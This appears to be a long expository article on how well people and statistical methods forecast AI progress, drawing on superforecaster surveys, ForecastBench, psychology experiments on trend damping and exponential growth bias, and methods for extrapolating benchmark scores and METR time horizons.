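In the first wave, and again about nine months later, panelists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average expected level.

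| Group | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, so they don't reflect changes in the panel's membership. The gap between superforecasters and experts halved because the superforecasters moved further. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely also rose, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

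About 74% of panelists changed their answers by no more than one level, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. People with access to the same news were thus revising their views in opposite directions. The increase in the averages is consistent with panelists having learned from faster progress, but it doesn't establish whether their first answers were too low, because the question is about 2040.

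### A laboratory test for virologists

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a separate study of the biological risks from language models, in which it asked experts when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most experts predicted 2030, but a model had already reached that level in early 2025. Like the AI researchers who in 2022 placed some existing abilities about five years away, these experts may not have known what the newest models could do.

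### When AI would match superforecasters

LEAP panelists also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' accuracy with that of superforecasters who took part in 2024. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

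Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's medians from a February 2026 report as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. For the best system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so a difference like the one observed could easily arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. The result doesn't show that AI has beaten superforecasters, so the panel's question remains open.

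Superforecasters had raised doubts about what an AI win would mean. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions that those people never answered. Many questions also concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to figures helps. Because many systems compete at once, one could also beat the human score by luck. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

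Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells the work of human superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. It also pointed out that superforecasters were well ahead on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too.

On Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so comparing them doesn't rely on old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system in summer 2026.

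According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extended the trend had expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. So far, that forecast looks closer to correct than any of the three LEAP medians. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 human baseline and make a clear win for either side easier to recognise.

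## Why forecasters who see a trend still aim low

In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a time-horizon forecast for December that followed the long-run trend almost exactly. The experts knew about the trend but expected it to slow, and their answers for 2030 implied that each doubling would soon take four to six times as long.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extend a rising series and have proposed several reasons why they forecast too low. Each reason would produce a different pattern of errors, so a set of forecasts can help distinguish between them.

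### Anchoring on the latest value

People who anchor start from a number already in front of them and adjust it too little. In a time series, that number is usually the latest value. If *x*₀ is the latest value and *x*ₜ is where the trend leads, an anchored forecast is

*f* = *x*₀ + *k*(*x*ₜ − *x*₀)

with *k* between 0 and 1. If the trend then continues, the pace ratio is 1/*k*, so a forecaster who makes half the necessary adjustment has a pace ratio of 2.

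If anchoring were the explanation, forecasts would fall short of the trend on every rising series and never go past it. AI forecasts don't follow that rule. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem was roughly flat during 2024, yet AI Digest respondents expected it to rise more than fourfold in a year. Anchoring may still explain some misses, such as the Metaculus forecasters' confidence that existing benchmark records would stand.

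### Harvey and Reimers's experiments

Anchoring was long the standard explanation for trend damping, the habit of forecasting a flatter trend than the past data show. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested anchoring against two other explanations. The first was that the experiments cause damping, because researchers usually show each participant a mixture of steep and shallow series, and people may drift towards the average of what they have just seen. The second was adaptation, meaning people have learned from experience that fast growth tends to slow down.

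In the first experiment, the researchers analysed forecasts from 662 online volunteers. Each volunteer saw 20 graphs showing 50 points of a company's past sales and forecast the next eight points. The curves followed *y* = 50 + 300(*x*/50)^*k*, plus random noise, so they accelerated when *k* was above 1 and levelled off when it was below 1. One group saw only accelerating curves, and the other saw a mixture that included flatter ones.

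Forecasts fell below most of the steeper curves but above those levelling off most sharply. Harvey and Reimers call the second error anti-damping. Anchoring can't produce anti-damping, which requires people to adjust too much. Two of the curves appeared in both groups, and people gave lower forecasts for them when the other curves they saw were flatter. More noise made the errors larger in both directions.

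The second experiment used straight lines and paid people about a dollar, plus bonuses for accuracy. The 243 participants included in the analysis still overestimated the shallowest lines and underestimated the steepest, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors.

Both results would also occur if people were averaging across the series they saw. In the third experiment, therefore, each of 965 people forecast only one series. They damped straight and accelerating series and showed weaker anti-damping on series that were levelling off. Seeing a mixture of graphs could not have caused this, which left adaptation as the remaining explanation.

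But Harvey and Reimers settled on adaptation by ruling out other explanations. They did not measure what kinds of growth their participants had met in daily life. The best direct support they cite is a 1983 study by Keren, who asked Canadians and Israelis to forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less. However, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines almost without bias but underestimated noisy exponential growth. The first result is hard to reconcile with Harvey and Reimers's experiments, in which participants damped straight lines.

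If AI forecasters are used to ordinary growth, their forecasts should drift towards a familiar rate and be too low for fast-growing quantities and too high for slow ones. Two answers in the AI Digest survey fit this. Measured from the starting values on the form, AI company revenue grew 6.5-fold, while the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. Public concern grew 1.4-fold, while the median forecast implied 4.4-fold growth. But two questions are weak evidence, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number for public concern. The Metaculus forecasts of research papers are evidence against this explanation, since forecasters there extended a fast trend and went too high.

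### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how far compounding growth will go. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example in which an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each value is about *e* (2.72) times the one before, so five years later the index should reach 22,026, which few people find believable.

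Wagenaar and Sagaria measured the size of the error in an earlier experiment. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* each year, people continue it as though it multiplied by α*e*^(β*b*), where α is a general readiness to write down large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they read numbers and 0.04 when they looked at graphs. With α equal to 1, someone reading the five numbers above would forecast 148 × *e*^(0.2 × 5), or about 400, which is too low by a factor of 55.

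People who extended a series one year at a time applied the same multiplier at every step. They recognised that the series was compounding but underestimated the rate. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help by showing 128 psychology students three, five or seven points covering the same rise. Students who saw seven points gave forecasts about a third as high as those who saw three.

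The researchers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring points, which shrink as points are added. If the same holds for AI, frequent model releases could make progress look slower, because each new model improves only a little on the last. This is a guess, since the experiment used abstract number series and 20-second answers.

People can be aware of the bias and still show it. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked Swiss university students about an outbreak that begins with 974 cases. Most of those who were told the daily growth rate underestimated the spread. When asked at the end of the study, most of them also thought other participants' answers had been too low.

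| Daily growth | Cases after 30 days | Median answer | Daily growth implied by the answer | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12,923 | 5,000 | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| 26% | 999,253 | 15,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published medians. Straight-line growth would give about 3,600 and 8,600 cases. Both medians are higher, so the typical student allowed for some compounding. *Intuition and exponential growth* also reports that 65% of students answered too low at the slower growth rate and 90% at the faster one.

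The students did even worse when they had to compare two growth rates. Slowing the outbreak's growth from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 986,000 infections in a month, but the median answer was 8,600. Someone who knows that AI progress has sped up may likewise underestimate how much further it will get as a result.

This bias should produce misses that are larger for faster growth and compound over time, because the forecaster applies too small a growth rate at every step. It explains some AI misses poorly. Many AI Digest respondents multiplied revenue by two or three for a single year. That involves no compounding, so their error was choosing too small a multiplier. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecasts don't fit well either, because a constant underestimate of the growth rate would have put their December forecast below the trend too. An expectation that growth will slow fits their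 answers better.

### The reasons AI Digest respondents gave

A few dozen AI Digest respondents explained their forecasts for Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark they underestimated most. According to Epoch AI, many wrote that the benchmark looked quite hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores, and they didn't explain how they turned that impression into a number.

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, cautious respondents argued that AI would need to understand what was on the screen, which language models did badly. But a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. FrontierMath had a more forbidding reputation. Forecasts for it went from far too low to somewhat too high once OpenAI announced o3's score. Respondents seem to have relied on the test's reputation until a single result contradicted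 it.

Forecasters who make this mistake can be expected to forecast too low on tests that sound difficult, even when scores have been rising steeply. The RE-Bench answers allow a small comparison with people who did use past data. Respondents who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their own answer a naive guess. Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on earlier rates of improvement, and the outcome, 1.13, fell in that range. Their forecasts differed because they didn't all measure the rate in the same way.

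Some respondents thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores, since these might attract scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out real attacks. This concern was reasonable because the question asked about reported scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that nobody will publish a new result, leaving the old record in place. Their overall median should then equal the 17th percentile of the scores they expect if somebody does publish, because (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6 is about 0.17. Their overall 90th percentile should fall only to the 83rd percentile of those scores. Doubts about publication should therefore produce a low median with a long upper range. On Cybench, 70% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, so most respondents had allowed for the actual result, though fewer than the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

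Fear of scrutiny can't explain the forecasts on the other safety questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI would have had the same motive to understate every kind of risk, but respondents gave better-than-even odds that its cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would rise, and both did.

Out-of-date starting values can be mistaken for any of these biases. If a forecaster uses the right growth rate but starts from a figure that is too low, the forecast will be too low by the same factor after one year or five, whereas the error from a low growth rate compounds every year. In the revenue forecasts, the outdated figure and the low growth rate contributed almost equally to the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high even though the organisers took several weeks to update the reference score of 55% on the form and some respondents reasoned from it.

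Respondents justified that high forecast by arguing that coding suited the new reasoning models, that companies worked hard to improve this particular score, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI's analyst finds all three arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. The same respondents overestimated progress on this benchmark, which they thought was within reach, but underestimated it on one they thought was hard.

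### Halfway between two trends

Todd gives a different explanation for his own errors. In early 2025 he could see a slow trend up to 2024 and a faster one since, and he did not know which would continue. He often forecast a point halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he says he also gave too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up further.

Suppose the new trend is twice as steep as the old one on a scale where both are straight lines. A forecast halfway between them assumes 1.5 times the old rate. If the fast trend continues, the pace ratio is 2/1.5, or about 1.3, and if the old trend returns, it is 1/1.5, or about 0.7. A forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely could get either result without having shown poor judgement, but all their forecasts will tend to miss in the same direction. Their intervals should include both trends.

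Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise a year later. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes her forecast of the longest software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026. The record in January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40.

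In February, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not take the figure literally. She was more impressed that, of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon, if anyone could still measure it, would pass 100 hours by December.

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was much closer to the old trend than to the new one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that rate, five hours would become about 54 in a year, above Cotra's 80th percentile. By January 2026, she also had a year more evidence for the faster trend than Todd had when he made his early forecasts.

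### Reading scores in percentage points

Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look much smaller than one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the two rises are 0.71 and 0.81. Someone who forecasts a rise from 10% to 12% expects a gain of only 0.20 log-odds, so if the score reaches 20% instead, the pace ratio is about 4.

Charts may encourage low forecasts by making early growth look flat. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The underestimates were largest when the chart had a linear scale running up to 10,000 cases, which suited a more advanced outbreak and flattened the early growth. A benchmark chart running from 0% to 100% also flattens growth at low scores,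 since a doubling from 2% to 4% covers a fiftieth of its height.

The error reverses near the top of the scale. A score that has risen from 50% to 70% should reach about 84% next on a steady log-odds trend, but someone adding percentage points would predict 90%. This mistake should make forecasts too low for benchmarks with low scores and too high for those past the middle. The AI Digest medians roughly follow that pattern. They were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% or more. However, some of the SWE-bench respondents mentioned the S-shaped curve, so they weren't simply adding points.

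Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If so, the mistakes were fixable errors of method, and a deep-seated bias is a less likely explanation in his case.

### The case for damping

Expecting growth to slow is often right. Harvey and Reimers list animal populations, tumours, new technologies and energy use among the many things that grow quickly at first and then level off. The simplest equation for such growth is

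d*y*/d*t* = *ry*(1 − *y*/*K*)

where *r* is the early growth rate and *K* is the limit. While *y* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Early data therefore say little about where the limit is.

Damping the trend improved longer-range forecasts in a comparison on 1,001 real series from the M1 forecasting competition. A later comparison on 3,003 series from the M3 competition confirmed this. The series in both came largely from business and economics.

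*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) describes the standard method, which Everette Gardner helped invent. An analyst estimates a series' current level and trend per period, then multiplies the trend by a damping parameter φ between 0 and 1 in each future period. The total rise after *h* periods is the trend multiplied by φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*.

| Damping parameter | Rise after 5 periods | Rise after 20 periods | Final rise |
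|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Here the current trend is one unit per period. Software chooses the φ that best fits the past data. It chose some damping for 84% of the M3 series, and in about half of those cases the forecast had almost no trend left. It kept the full trend for about 12% of the series.

Gardner also cites a book by Stephen Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets. Most were too high, and the largest errors came from forecasts of accelerating growth. In early 2025, someone who had read only this literature would have had good reason to distrust a steepening AI trend.

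Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied the argument directly to AI. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. By their estimate, growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025 and might soon level off. They offered this as evidence that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a plateau, not as a forecast.

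Later results went against the plateau. The fitted curve levels off at twice the height it had when acceleration ended in June 2025, so the horizon could double at most once after that. But the estimates rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, still found exponential growth when they reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026.

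Ge and colleagues also explain how such a trend can outlast the technologies behind it. They treat a model's ability as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for basic language models and one for the reasoning methods that companies added from late 2024. As the first curve levels off, the second drives further growth, and the combined curve can look exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. On this view, each method flattens as the damping argument predicts, but anyone forecasting the total also has to judge whether another method will arrive in time.

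Damping is therefore a good default for AI measures that are close to a limit. It would have helped on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already past the middle of the range. It also suits measures that depend on how quickly people and institutions change. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and, once the starting figure is corrected, LEAP's experts overestimated how quickly the share of AI-assisted work hours would grow.

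The case for damping is much weaker when a benchmark's scores are low. A score of 2% is on the part of the S-curve where yearly gains in points are still growing, so damping them makes the forecast too low even if scores eventually flatten as expected.

The evidence for damping also comes mostly from noisy data. Gardner notes that φ will be close to 1, which means little damping, when a series has a strong trend and little noise. He also warns that the method can forecast too low for strongly trending series. METR reported that a straight line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizons, so Gardner's method would probably have damped that trend very little.

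Gardner also disagrees with a published rule that forecasters should pull a recent trend back towards the long-term one, which is roughly what Todd and Cotra did. He knows of no evidence for the rule. He argues that long-term trends eventually end, and that the change will at first look like a short-term departure. His example is a product whose sales are about to flatten, but the reasoning applies equally to a trend that is about to steepen.

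### Bias or real acceleration

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how the series continues, so a forecast that departs from the trend is wrong by definition. Nobody knew in advance how AI progress would continue. Forecasters whose predictions were too low may have misjudged the trend, or they may have judged it correctly and progress then sped up.

The pace ratio can separate these if there is an agreed trend baseline:

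*R* = (actual change / baseline change) × (baseline change / forecast change)

The first part measures how much progress sped up after the forecast, and the second measures how far the forecaster departed from the trend. For the AI Digest revenue question, with the corrected starting value and the 3.1-fold growth of 2024 as the baseline, the first part is about 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. For a respondent who assumed threefold growth, the second part is about 1.03, so nearly all of the miss came from acceleration. For one who assumed twofold growth, it is 1.6, so more of the miss came from departing from the trend than from acceleration.

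AI progress did accelerate. Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by about 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 and by about 32 in the two years after that. But the acceleration cannot explain the forecasts that were already too low before 2024, such as Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU in both 2022 and 2023.

Repeated surprises are more informative than single ones, because a reasonable forecaster raises their expectations after the first. The author at Redwood Research did not revise much when two models beat expectations in late 2025, since some variation is normal, but took it more seriously when the next generation beat expectations too. But a forecaster whose medians were right would still see two such surprises in a row a quarter of the time, if the surprises were independent.

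Whether forecasters appear to have underestimated a trend can depend on the baseline. LEAP's experts forecast a doubling time of seven months for the rest of 2026. That matches the trend since 2019, so by that baseline they showed no bias, and any miss will be the result of acceleration. But horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2025, and by that baseline the experts expected half the rate they could already see. This second comparison assumes that horizons at 80% reliability, which they were forecasting, grow as fast as those at 50%.

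Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that for AI systems, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend in task length may therefore be an uneven trend in ability, and two analysts with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether progress had sped up before the forecasters gave their answers.

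## Building a baseline from past performance

An analyst needs a trend baseline to judge other people's forecasts and to make new ones. To fit the baseline, the analyst has to choose the measure, the scale, the shape of the curve and the years to include. For AI, the choice of years alone can change a one-year forecast by a factor of nearly four.

### Preparing the scores

A good measure has scores well above zero and still has room to rise. If a model answers *n* questions and gets a share *p* right, the standard error of its log-odds is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). On a 100-question test, this is 0.20 at a score of 50%, but 0.46 at 95% and 0.71 at 2%, because scores near either end depend on a handful of questions. FrontierMath was hard to extrapolate at 2% in late 2024 and is hard again now that models score 94%.

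The analyst then keeps only the record scores, since an average would mix leading models with small, cheap ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested several ways of extrapolating benchmark scores, keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. But the highest of many noisy scores is often inflated by luck.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the effort people put into a model's tools, prompts and number of attempts. With a simple setup, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best public setup using the same model reached 62.2%, which is 1.2 higher in log-odds. A series that starts with simple setups and ends with elaborate ones will therefore overstate how fast the models themselves improved.

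### Fitting and backtesting a curve

The simplest fit relates the score *y* directly to the release date *x*:

*y* = σ(*ax* + *b*), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*))

This is the logistic curve again, so it is a straight line in log-odds. Pimpale and colleagues compared it with a two-step method that goes through a measure of general ability, *z*:

*z* = *cx* + *d*

*y* = σ(*ez* + *f*)

One choice for *z* is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Another is the first principal component of the models' scores on other benchmarks, a single number that captures about 80% of the variation between models.

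Substituting the first equation into the second gives *y* = σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which has the same shape as the direct fit. But fitting the two equations separately lets the analyst estimate the pace of progress, *c*, from ratings that have no ceiling, and the conversion to scores, *e* and *f*, from every model instead of only the record-holders.

To backtest the methods on six benchmarks, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For record-setting models, predicting scores directly from release date had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced this to 9.5 points, and using the principal component instead reduced it to 8.2. They chose Elo for their real forecasts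 because nearly every leading model has a rating.

These are root-mean-square errors, which treat high and low misses alike, so a method could do well in the backtest and still forecast too low nearly every time. To check for this bias, the analyst would also need the pace ratio at each cut-off date.

### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks that AI Digest respondents had also forecast. Epoch AI's outcomes for the end of 2025 are close enough to the forecasts' target dates to score both sets.

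| Benchmark | Fitted forecast | AI Digest median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The first two fitted forecasts are for the best available setups. The pace ratio is 0.7 for SWE-bench Verified, measured from 62.2%, and 1.7 or 2.0 for Cybench, depending on whether the starting score was 35% or 45%. The RE-Bench forecast is for a simple setup, because no public scores existed for elaborate ones, so its low value is weak evidence. The simple-setup forecasts for the other two benchmarks were 54% and 55%, and the record scores can't be used to check them.

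The curve was slightly closer than the survey's median on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but it missed in the same direction as the survey both times, so human caution can't fully explain the Cybench miss. The researchers had noticed that elaborate setups raised Cybench scores much less than SWE-bench scores, probably because few people had tried to improve Cybench scores. Past records may therefore have understated what models could already do. The researchers had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

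The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high partly because it assumed a maximum score of 100%. If faulty problems limit scores to 90%, the same rise in log-odds from 62.2% gives a forecast of 81%, almost exactly the actual score. Refitting the whole curve with that limit would give a somewhat higher forecast, since the past rise would look steeper too.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

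Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to supply a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining 38 of them into one scale. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = σ(α*_b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and α*_b* measures how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

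The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with at least four scores. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so they set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The information about the difference between the two models comes from harder tests.

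This fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the measure as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues also converted the scale into time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This method gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. A rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months, although the researchers also describe the doubling time as around five months. Starting from five hours, the horizon after 13 months would be about 45 hours at the faster rate and 30 hours at the slower one. The researchers' own extrapolation to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

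A single number leaves out what particular companies are good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse. The index also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well enough on them to locate the middle of the curve. An analyst who uses it to forecast scores on a new benchmark may therefore predict progress later than it happens.

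### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum, which makes it attractive for long-range trends. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. It estimates the length of tasks that nobody completed or attempted.

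An AI agent then attempts each task several times. As METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of *h* over time.

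If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its chance of success can still vary widely from one two-hour task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If every estimate of how long a task takes a human were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make the longest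 tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower.

### Choosing the years to fit

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Extending each rate from GPT-5, released that month, and comparing the projections with later results gives a small backtest of which rate to use.

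| Doubling time | Horizon by late November 2025 | Horizon by early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 185 days | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 135 days | 4.0 hours | 5.8 hours |
| METR's later estimate | 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The shortest window gave the closest forecast both times, but it was still too low. But reasons to expect fast progress can also mislead. Greenblatt had earlier found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, when GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

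A short window also makes the slope less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. With six such measurements spread evenly over a year, the standard error of the slope is about 0.6 doublings a year. If the same six are spread over six months, it doubles to 1.2. A shorter window usually contains fewer models too, which increases the uncertainty further.

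By early 2026, analysts had a full year of rapid growth to consider. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, though its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Part of the speed came from companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for correct answers. Once that spending is a sizable share of the total, it can't keep growing so much faster than other spending.

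Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 left 13 months until the end of 2026. Growth from five hours over that time gives:

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 48 hours |
| 3.5 months | 66 hours |

Cotra's January forecast was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. It implied a less than one-in-five chance that the previous year's pace would continue.

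An interval that takes both the slow and the fast trends seriously can have the same relative width. Halfway between the slowest and fastest rates is about 2.6 doublings a year, which leads to 34 hours. If the starting horizon is uncertain by half a doubling and the rate by 0.6 doublings a year, the standard error after 13 months is

√(0.5² + (0.6 × 13/12)²) ≈ 0.8 doublings

The 20th and 80th percentiles are then about 21 and 56 hours. Cotra's interval had a reasonable width and differed from this one mostly because its centre was lower. Even this forecast gives only about a 3% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, which became Cotra's new guess less than two months later.

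METR's time-horizon estimate rose from five hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, a doubling time of two months, which is faster than any of the trends. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private, and the doubling time is then about four and a half months, close to the 2025 trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from a few public machine-learning tasks of a kind that Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

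Cotra's new guess is roughly what the fast trend gives from the higher starting point. With a doubling every 3.5 months, 12 hours in February grows to about 100 hours by the end of December, and 7.2 hours grows to about 60. She also had evidence from AI agents that had already written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, work that would take people weeks or months.

In Planned Obsolescence she also questions whether hours are still a sensible unit for tasks this long. People can divide a month-long project into parts and hand them out, which they can seldom do with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into them, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well takes a lot of understanding. To the extent that it does work, a straight line through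 past horizons will be too low.

### Testing for a change of slope

An analyst who suspects that a trend has steepened can add one term to the straight line:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ)

The slope is *b* before the date τ and *b* + *c* after it. If *c* is clearly above zero and the bent line predicts held-out models better than the straight one, the evidence favours a real change.

The usual significance test works only if the analyst chose the date of the bend, τ, in advance, for example because a new training method came out then. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best will often find a large apparent bend even when the underlying trend is straight. To correct for this, the analyst can simulate many straight-line series with the same amount of noise, search each in the same way, and count how often a bend as large as the observed one appears.

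The result also depends on which model the baseline starts from. Epoch AI's index rose slowly in the 15 months after GPT-4 and much faster later, but GPT-4 was an unusually large step, so the period right after it was likely to look slow. A test that includes the models before GPT-4 is less likely to give a misleading result.

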